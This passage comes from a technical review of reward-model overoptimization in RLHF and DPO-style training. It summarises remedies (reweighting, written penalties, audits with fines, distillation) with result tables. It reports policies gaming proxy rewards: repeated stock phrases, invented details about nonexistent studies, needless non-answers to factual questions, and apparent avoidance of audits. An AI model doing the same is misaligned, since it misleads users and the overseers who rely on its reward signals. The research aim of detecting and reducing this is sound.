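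This version requires U, which nobody knows in practice. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from two successive reward models. If refitting lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high. Similar formulas exist for pairwise comparisons, but they multiply the error by an inner product of two gradients. When this product is negative, the correction raises the score of an overrated response.

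Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. In each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. A frozen one-billion-parameter model supplied the preference labels for refitting the reward model. A separate model then compared the final policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

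| Method against ordinary iterated training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Unlike the baseline, the first version used the labeling model to choose among the eight responses, so part of its advantage comes from extra preference information. The lookahead result is the fairer test of foresight, and it is modest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

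The theory also makes strong assumptions. The reward model must train nearly to convergence between policy updates, the functions involved must be smooth, and the reward model's loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Strong convexity guarantees a single best reward model for each policy and makes the matrix in the exact term invertible. It holds if training changes only a linear last layer and includes a penalty on the squared weights. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that strong convexity doesn't hold globally for large neural reward models.

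### Refitting without new labels

Iterated RLHF is effective but expensive and slow, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, mainly because every round needs new annotations. One way to save labels is to reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss on each pair of responses a and b by

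w = π(a | x) · π(b | x) / (π₀(a | x) · π₀(b | x))

The prompts and the labelers' choices follow the same distribution under π₀ and π, so they cancel out of the ratio. The weighted loss averaged over pairs from π₀ therefore equals the ordinary loss averaged over pairs from π. The weighting matters when the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly and so has to make errors somewhere. Ordinary training favors accuracy on π₀'s responses, even with unlimited data, while the weights favor accuracy on the current policy's responses.

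Weighting the comparisons increases variance. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be enormous for language models. If the policy has made each response in a pair e²⁰ times as likely as it was under π₀, the weight is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, and a few such pairs would dominate the loss. The group therefore raised the weights to the power η = 0.001, which turns e⁴⁰ into 1.04, so nearly all the comparisons have about the same weight when the reward model is refitted.

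Yet the method raised win rates. The group refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model judging Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with three stages of training, and Pythia 6.9B's rose from 64.9% with GRPO to 79.8%.

Most of this gain seems to come from the new reference. In a single-seed test with Pythia 1B, PPO scored 59.6%, and moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Adding the refitted reward model gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, but this further gain of one to four points is about as large as the differences between seeds. Reference resets alone also gave a large gain in Ackermann's later experiments with the same policy and task. Comparing the method with an equally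 weighted refit would isolate the effect of the weights.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update a small part of the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, passes the policy's last-layer hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token) to the reward model through an attention module, and trains only this module and the scoring layer. For each prompt, R2M uses the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones, so it needs no human labels.

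The next table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2. RLOO, a method related to GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 22.9% |
| RLOO, fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| RLOO, updating only the scoring layer | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with noise in place of the hidden states | 25.4% |

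The hidden states evidently carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run. But the reward model chooses its own training labels, so training on them cannot show where its preferences are wrong. If it overrates long answers, its highest-scoring response will tend to be long, and the update will reinforce the mistake. Huang and colleagues report that R2M moved the policy further from the reference and still improved its benchmark scores. They did not track gold reward during training, so it isn't clear how far R2M postpones a decline.

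### Penalties written during training

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and correct the reward as exploits appear. In Dynalize, the method of Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses after every five training steps. It looks for bad habits among those that the reward model scores above their group's average, and adds at most one written penalty to a list. A second language model checks every training response against the list, and the reward becomes

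r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty stays on the list until no sampled responses trigger it. It deters a habit only if it subtracts more from the score than the habit adds. For example, a deduction between 0.3 and 0.8 deters the policy from opening with a stock phrase that adds 0.3, but not from a habit that adds 0.8.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counseling and fiction. For counseling, they used a reward model trained on psychologists' annotations and separately evaluated the model with MindEval, which rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. For fiction, they used a reward model trained on human preferences between stories and a creative-writing benchmark scored out of 100.

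| | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The final scores overstate Dynalize's advantage over a developer who stops training at the right time, because the reward model alone did much better at its best checkpoint than at the end. Dynalize still led in that comparison, by 0.23 and 3.2 points. Its performance also declined slightly after its peak, so it didn't eliminate overoptimization.

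Without penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of the fiction run, the policy named the internet forum that the prompts came from in 59% of its reasoning traces, up from 1%. Many of these habits are harmless in a single response and become a problem when the policy repeats them everywhere, so they are hard to catch by labeling responses one pair at a time.

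About half of the final counseling gain comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, natural and unformulaic language, which overlaps with what the penalties target. The model that wrote the penalties also played the patient and judged the conversations. Favoritism in the judging is an unlikely explanation for the gain, because two other judges found similar or larger gains in the same conversations.

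Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the discovered habits could be used to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from training responses. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. Retraining on these pairs plus the original 30,000 or so comparisons barely changed test accuracy, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a policy was trained against the new model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits that appeared this time were different, and adding Dynalize to the retrained model again gave better results than using that model alone.

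This repair was done only once, and its pairs relied on the old reward model's scores instead of new human comparisons. It is therefore a weaker treatment than the full loop that Wolf and colleagues studied, though they also found errors left after four rounds. Dynalize can penalize a behavior only after the policy has begun to show it, and only if the language model that reads the samples flags it as a fault. Random audits with a gold reward would not depend on that language model, but would require gold scores throughout training.

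## Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO, train a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. Overoptimization still occurs, with the policy's quality rising and then falling, because the loss uses the policy itself as an implicit reward model, which also has errors.

### The reward implicit in a policy

DPO starts from the earlier formula for the KL-regularized optimum, in which each reward equals β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus β log C(x). Nobody can compute C(x), but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the policy in training in place of π*. Its implicit reward is

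r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

If a labeler preferred response a to response b, the implicit margin is m = r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b), and the DPO loss is −log σ(m). This is the usual reward model loss with the policy's log-ratios as the scores. Minimizing it requires neither sampling nor reinforcement learning. Each update moves the policy's weights along

β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(a | x) − ∇log π(b | x)]

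so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly count most. The factor σ(−m) is 0.88 at m = −2 and 0.12 at m = 2.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the data cover every response and the policy can represent any distribution. Neither condition holds for a language model. RLHF also computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO uses the penalty's coefficient, β, only in a loss on fixed pairs of responses. That loss does not measure how likely other responses have become.

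β constrains the policy even less when labels are scarce. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a response a that people prefer to b 80% of the time. The true reward difference is log 4, so at β = 1 the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a against b by 4. But if the two are compared only once, the DPO loss keeps falling as m grows, so at its minimum the losing response has zero probability, whatever β is. The same happens with three comparisons if they all agree, which they do 52% of the time. A separate reward model is trained with the same loss, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it underfits such labels. Its scores stay finite, which keeps the policy closer to π₀.

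### Probability that leaves the data

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between two probabilities, not their sum. In this example, β is 0.1 and the policy starts at π₀.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All others | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 60% | 0.6% | 39.4% | 0.489 |
| Policy B | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.489 |

Policy B has the same loss as policy A, even though the preferred response has become less likely and most of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example with contradictory labels. If one labeler prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and π₀ gives both responses the same probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever a and b are equally likely, so a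 third response can take almost all the probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this fall extends beyond the training pairs to test data.

An update on one preference pair may not make the preferred response more likely, because responses share parameters in a network. It always would if each response had a separate parameter. The score (logit) of a possible next token is the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and that token's vector. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along the difference between the two token vectors, so whatever those vectors have in common cancels.

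Suppose that the token vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (1, 2) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", where the first coordinate represents negation and the second emphasis. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), so the update reduces emphasis without supporting negation. Moving the hidden vector by (0, −2) lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, and leaves "Yes" unchanged. If the three words started at 60%, 20% and 20%, they end at 29%, 1% and 70%. (The token vectors change during training too, which this example ignores.)

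Razin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. As OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

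In a more worrying test, the group used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model and marked refusals as better than compliant answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a small reward model chose between them. Training instead lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

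Pairs of similar responses cause most of the displacement. Let h_a and h_b be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

h_a · h_b − ‖h_a‖²

In tests on sets of 512 pairs, the probability of the preferred responses always fell more in sets with higher scores, while similarity in wording predicted little. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised loss did. Keeping much more than 15% brought the drop back, so this remedy discards most of the data.

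### Win rates against distance

To find out how quality changes with distance from π₀, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three losses, each with seven values of β:

DPO: −log σ(m)

IPO: (m − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)

GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model moved furthest from π₀, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

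Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected overoptimization in RLHF, while a larger reward model reduced it. In a direct alignment algorithm, the policy is also the reward model, so the two results are compatible.

With a small β, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline began before the policy had seen any pair twice, so it doesn't require repeated passes over the data.

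Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, using the win rate in place of gold reward. The law had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support measuring distance by d, but they don't show that direct alignment follows the reinforcement learning law in particular.

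Length explains only part of the decline. Adding a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model improved length-corrected win rates, but quality still peaked and then fell, perhaps more sharply than without the penalty. At small KL divergences, the penalized model did worse than the unpenalized one. Length mattered more for weaker models, accounting for much more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones.

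A fall in the likelihood of the preferred responses is not a reliable warning sign either. As their likelihood fell, the win rate first improved and only later declined. Some fall is expected because π₀ has usually had supervised training on these responses, so almost any move away from π₀ makes them less likely.

A developer can't choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate among DPO policies of the same size. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving while the win rate peaked and then declined. Finding the peak requires judging responses that the policy generates.

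### Giving the margin a finite target

IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, changes the policy's objective to the probability that people prefer its response to one drawn from a fixed policy, minus the usual KL penalty. That probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty still matters when every label agrees. For a dataset of pairs, this objective leads to the squared loss above, which is lowest at m = 1.

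Reward model distillation takes the target from a separate reward model instead. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit an ordinary reward model r to the preferences. They then train the policy, without reinforcement learning, to minimize

(r(x, a) − r(x, b) − m)²

The reward model can score all the responses in advance, it can be larger than the policy, and the pairs used for distillation need no labels.

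Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, which corresponds to an 82% chance that the preferred response wins. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up (positive) or down (negative).

| Current margin m | DPO | IPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −4 | −3 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −18 | −17 |

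DPO keeps increasing the margin between the preferred and rejected responses until training ends, although its gradient weakens as the margin grows. Distillation stops at a margin of 1.5 and IPO at 1. The policy may still move far from the reference model, because a margin of 1.5 at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 3.3 million. Distillation's finite target also depends on the reward model not having overfitted the same preference labels.

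IPO's target margin is the same for every pair, however strong the preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this margin is added to whatever preference π₀ already has. At β = 0.2, IPO's target multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 148. If π₀ makes the worse response 1,000 times as likely as the better one, it is still about 7 times as likely at that target.

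Extra evidence can even bring IPO's scores closer together. If people prefer b to a and c to b, the fitted gap between a and c is two margins. Fisch and colleagues show that adding a comparison in which c beats a shrinks the gap to 1.33 margins, even though it should increase confidence that c is better.

Neither IPO nor distillation determines the total probability of a pair. Policies A and B in the earlier table have the same margin, so IPO and distillation each give them the same loss, as DPO does. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation recovers the KL optimum, but only if the pairs cover all possible responses.

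Their pessimistic version adds a penalty that does address displacement. Given a family of reward models r₁, …, r_k, it minimizes

min over i of [distillation loss for rᵢ] + γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The policy follows whichever reward model it already matches best. The KL divergence here has π₀ as its first argument, so it averages −log π(y | x) over the reference policy's responses and grows when the policy stops producing them.

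Fisch and colleagues derive this loss from a policy that maximizes its advantage over π₀ under the worst reward model in the family. They state that this policy is the one closest to π₀ among the KL optima for the family's reward models. This can fail for a finite family. Suppose that one reward model scores response A as 1 and response B as 0, another does the reverse, and π₀ produces each response half the time. The best worst-case policy is π₀ itself, but each KL optimum favors one of the responses. Adding the average of the two reward models to the family removes the problem. RPO, the added supervised loss described earlier, relies on a similar convexity condition.

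To test distillation on biased data, Fisch and colleagues relabeled pairs of Reddit summaries with an oracle reward model, which they also used to evaluate the final policies. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher, so training sets that favored shorter ones were the harder test. When the longer summary was preferred in at most half the pairs, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and distilling an ensemble of five reward models generally worked best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best.

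The ensemble's members trained on subsets in which the longer response was preferred at different rates, so some of them lacked the bias of the full training set. Building these subsets required knowing the bias. An ensemble of successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which the researchers added no bias, the five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons with the supervised model, against 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparison it beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. These experiments compared tuned policies, so they show better resistance to biased data but not how far distillation delays a decline.

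### Fresh responses

Other remedies change which responses the loss covers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reweight the original preference pairs to resemble the current policy's responses, as Ackermann and colleagues did for reward models. Online DPO instead samples new pairs from the current policy. These pairs must be labeled, usually by a separate reward model, so the method is less simple than standard DPO.

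In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of sampling by training with the IPO loss both online and offline on four datasets. The online version got its labels from a preference model trained on the same comparisons that the offline version used. Both versions overoptimized, but online training generally gave better responses at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak in quality on every dataset. If anything, the comparison favored offline training, because its results came from a sweep of settings while the online runs used only one.

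Neither broader coverage nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training, and larger policies did not close it. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at classifying pairs of responses but worse at generating responses. Offline training improved when its data came from a distribution close to that of the starting policy, a setup that resembles the first stage of online training.

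The new responses need not come from the very latest version of the policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated responses. An 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the responses to ordinary instructions, and an automatic checker graded the mathematics answers. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-controlled win rates, and Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

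| Training | Steps between updates | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | – | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Updating every 10 steps gave nearly all of the gain on instructions, and every 100 steps was enough for mathematics. The instruction results come from checkpoints chosen by the training reward model's length-adjusted score on held-out prompts, so they show that fresh responses produce a better policy, but not what happens if training continues.

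The separate reward model may account for part of online DPO's advantage. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO on Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A preference model that started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons labeled the new pairs. Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes, although the new labels contained no information beyond the original data. The preference model estimated preference probabilities better than offline DPO's implicit reward did and was more accurate on newly generated responses.

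They therefore distilled the preference model into the policy without generating new responses. If p is its estimate that people prefer a to b, the loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

which is lowest at σ(m) = p. For p = 82%, that is a margin of 1.5, the same target as in Fisch and colleagues' method. The full method, DP3O, mixes these soft labels with the original ones. It performed about as well as iterative DPO in 42% less training time, which suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit of iteration from better labels on the old responses. The policy also never trains on the preference model's scores for its own new responses, so it has less opportunity to seek out that model's errors than it would in online DPO.

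## Better reward models or more cautious optimizers

Developers can respond to overoptimization by improving the reward model or by optimizing against it less. Labels and computation used for one approach are unavailable for the other. Under the law that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), so a reward model that halves β doubles the highest achievable gold reward. Even a perfect stopping rule for the old reward model can only reach the old peak. Neither approach is enough alone. In the bound by Aouad and colleagues, the gain depends on the smaller of the KL budget and a limit set by the amount of preference data.

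In three repeats of Ackermann and colleagues' AlpacaFarm pipeline, win rates varied far more between reward models than between the KL penalty and gradient regularization, so the reward model may matter more than the choice between these two methods.

### How much of the gain is real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's gain in proxy reward the gold reward supports. They put both rewards on a common scale, where one unit is a standard deviation of the scores of supervised models' responses, and call the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent". Their main measure is

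capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward)/(gain in proxy reward)

It is 0 if the whole gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if gold reward fell. The policies and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning at β = 0.005, the gold reward did not support 41% to 66% of the proxy gain:

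| | Qwen proxy | Llama proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama policy | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Gold reward leveled off but hardly fell, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which the group credits to the KL penalty. In single runs, the drop was 0.067 at β = 0.001 and no more than 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. The cautious optimizer therefore prevented a loss here, but the later steps still barely improved gold reward.

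Part of the index reflects ordinary regressional Goodhart. The proxies' scores correlated at about 0.71 with the gold reward. If the scores were jointly normal, selecting for a high proxy score would raise gold reward by 0.71 for every unit of proxy reward, giving an index of 0.29. Best-of-n gave similar values, between 0.24 and 0.37 at 4 nats. The higher values after reinforcement learning suggest that the policies also moved to responses on which the proxies were less accurate.

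More preference data reduced the unsupported share. At best-of-64, the average index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 training pairs to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. Using the same model family for the policy and the proxy made little difference, changing the index by at most 0.027.

The proxies also determined which bad habits the policies learned. The Qwen and Llama proxies used for reinforcement learning were both 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. When asked about studies, laws and novels that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details at least 97% of the time. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so only 17% and 30% of the time, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither proxy gave correct answers higher scores than the wrong answers a user had suggested.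 Training for fewer steps might have weakened these habits, but a reward model that checks facts would remove the incentive for them.

### Auditing a fraction of the responses

An accurate evaluator that is too expensive for every training response can still check some of them. Wang and colleagues audited each response with probability p. Unaudited responses earned the proxy score r, and audited ones earned

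g − F · max(0, r − g − τ)

where g is the gold reward, F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance. If r = 3, g = 1 and τ = 0.5, an audited response earns −6.5 with F = 5 and −74 with F = 50. The group kept p · F equal to 1, so that rarer audits carried proportionally larger fines.

The next table gives results for a Qwen policy and proxy reward model. Win rates are against the supervised model, as judged by two Gemma 4 models that were not used in training.

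| Method | Win rate | Gold reward | Capture index | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.666 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 424 |
| Audit 2%, F = 50 | 0.672 | 1.72 | 0.20 | 479 |
| Audit 5%, F = 20 | 0.709 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 416 |
| Audit 20%, F = 5 | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.11 | 504 |
| Audit 5%, no fine | 0.680 | 1.73 | 0.37 | 423 |
| Targeted audit, F = 20 | 0.731 | 1.67 | 0.05 | 470 |
| Gold reward throughout | 0.757 | 2.24 | −0.26 | 525 |
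| Length penalty | 0.604 | 1.27 | 0.60 | 152 |
| Minimum of two families | 0.614 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 728 |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines. The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit probability p (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Large fines probably made training noisy, because the algorithm did not rescale advantages. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits and −7.5 with 20%, so a few fined responses could dominate an update. An algorithm that normalizes or clips advantages might narrow the difference. Frequent audits also put more gold reward into training. With 5% audits, removing the fine cut the improvement in win rate from 0.043 to 0.014, which suggests that the fines caused most of the improvement, but there was no such control at 20%.

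The targeted version audited a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it well above the Llama proxy. The group set the threshold to catch 5% of responses, but it caught 8.2% as the policy changed. Per audit, targeting raised the win rate about as much as random 5% audits did. A slight excess of responses fell just below the threshold, consistent with the policy learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was within the margin of error.

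The length penalty and the two-family minimum both did worse than no mitigation. The group tested each with only two seeds, and the minimum's win rate varied considerably between them. The group chose the penalty's strength in 150-step pilots to keep responses near the supervised model's 240 tokens. Over 600 steps, responses shrank to 152 tokens, so a milder penalty might have done less harm.

A 5% audit used about 15,000 gold scores, yet the proxy was trained on only 3,000 pairs. The study doesn't show whether those gold scores would have helped more as training data for the proxy.

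### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a follow-up by the same group, Wang and colleagues took policies trained without audits and replaced the old proxy with one trained on 80,000 pairs. After 200 further steps, gold reward was 0.27 standard deviations higher than in runs that kept the old proxy. Auditing 20% of responses for 600 steps had raised it by 0.23. The comparison is rough because the two experiments started from different policies, but it suggests that better data can raise gold reward as much as frequent audits. Switching to a Llama reward model about as accurate as the old proxy also raised gold reward, by 0.07, perhaps because the policies had already learned the old proxy's particular errors.

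The paper's main contribution is a way to predict such effects before training. A developer samples responses from the current policy and scores them with both reward models. For any feature f of a response, such as its number of headers, the forecast is

change in average f ≈ κ · E[Cov(f, r_new − r_old)]

with the covariance taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Suppose that one training step multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr), up to normalization. For small η, this changes the average of f by η · Cov(f, r). Switching reward models therefore changes the step's effect by η · Cov(f, r_new − r_old), and early in training κ is η times the number of steps. At the KL optimum, κ would be 1/β.

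For example, suppose four responses have 0, 0, 10 and 10 headers, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The covariance between header count and score change is 1, so headers should become more common, whether or not the developer meant to encourage them.

To test the forecast, the group built eight reward models that scored headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower than before, plus a placebo with no such changes. They fixed the forecasts first, then trained six starting policies against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs of 200 steps each. They set aside two of the edited reward models, under a rule also chosen beforehand, because responses grew until many reached the length limit.

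For the remaining six, the covariance explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length. It also correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign for every starting policy. Measuring each feature's effect on the score separately, by deleting the feature and rescoring the response, explained only 50%. Length accounts for most of the difference. Rewarding headers can also raise the scores of the longer responses that contain them, and of the two methods, only the covariance captures this effect.

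Forecasts of overoptimization itself did not hold up as long. With rent in place of f, the formula's ranking of the six edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their effects over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. The observed early ranking also reversed, so a 30-step trial run would have misled a developer just as badly. Policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that lowered the score for headers, and rent rose most where policies had moved furthest, but the group found this pattern only afterwards. With three real replacements for the proxy, the ranking did not reverse.

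A low forecast of rent doesn't guarantee a better policy either, because rent also stays low when a policy gains little of either reward. When applied retrospectively to 13 mitigations from the audit study, the formula ranked their effects on rent at step 100 with a correlation of 0.97, but ranked their effects on gold reward with a correlation of only 0.40.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing a known bias from a reward model changes which responses the policy favors, and the policy may favor another bias instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish this outcome from a successful repair.

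A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the true reward is quality alone, while the proxy is quality plus 0.5 times length plus some multiple of confidence. Among the reference policy's responses, the three features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With β = 1, the KL optimum shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the proxy. Deleting the length term from the proxy therefore changes average confidence by −0.5 times the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality by −0.5 times the correlation between length and quality.

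| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | Successful repair |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.20 | +0.15 | Repair with a side effect |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | +0.20 | −0.15 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | Overcorrection |

The four rows have the same proxy, true reward and repair, and differ only in the reference policy. A benchmark of other models' responses therefore gives the same results in all four cases, even if it includes the true reward of every response.

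The proof doesn't cover tests that sample from the policy itself. In this example, the covariance forecast with κ = 1/β gives exactly the changes in the table, if the developer thinks to measure confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by comparing the true reward and other biases of policies optimized with and without the repair. They recommend using at least two reference policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, though a bias missing from that list could still grow unnoticed.

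To test whether a length penalty shifts optimization pressure to other features, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, which uses open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the loss of accuracy. But the rise in confidence is small, and short answers may be less accurate for other reasons, such as leaving less room to reason. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the penalty hurt accuracy than that it moved pressure from length to confidence.

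They also retested a published method that removes the link between reward and length. On one benchmark, it cut the average size of the correlation across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four of the strongest reward models favored shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. None of the 30 mitigation papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. But Dynalize, which repeatedly searches for new habits to penalize during training, did improve results, so the harm isn't inevitable.

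### Reward model accuracy and policy quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this measure against human votes. Nine reward models each ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each model's rankings to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

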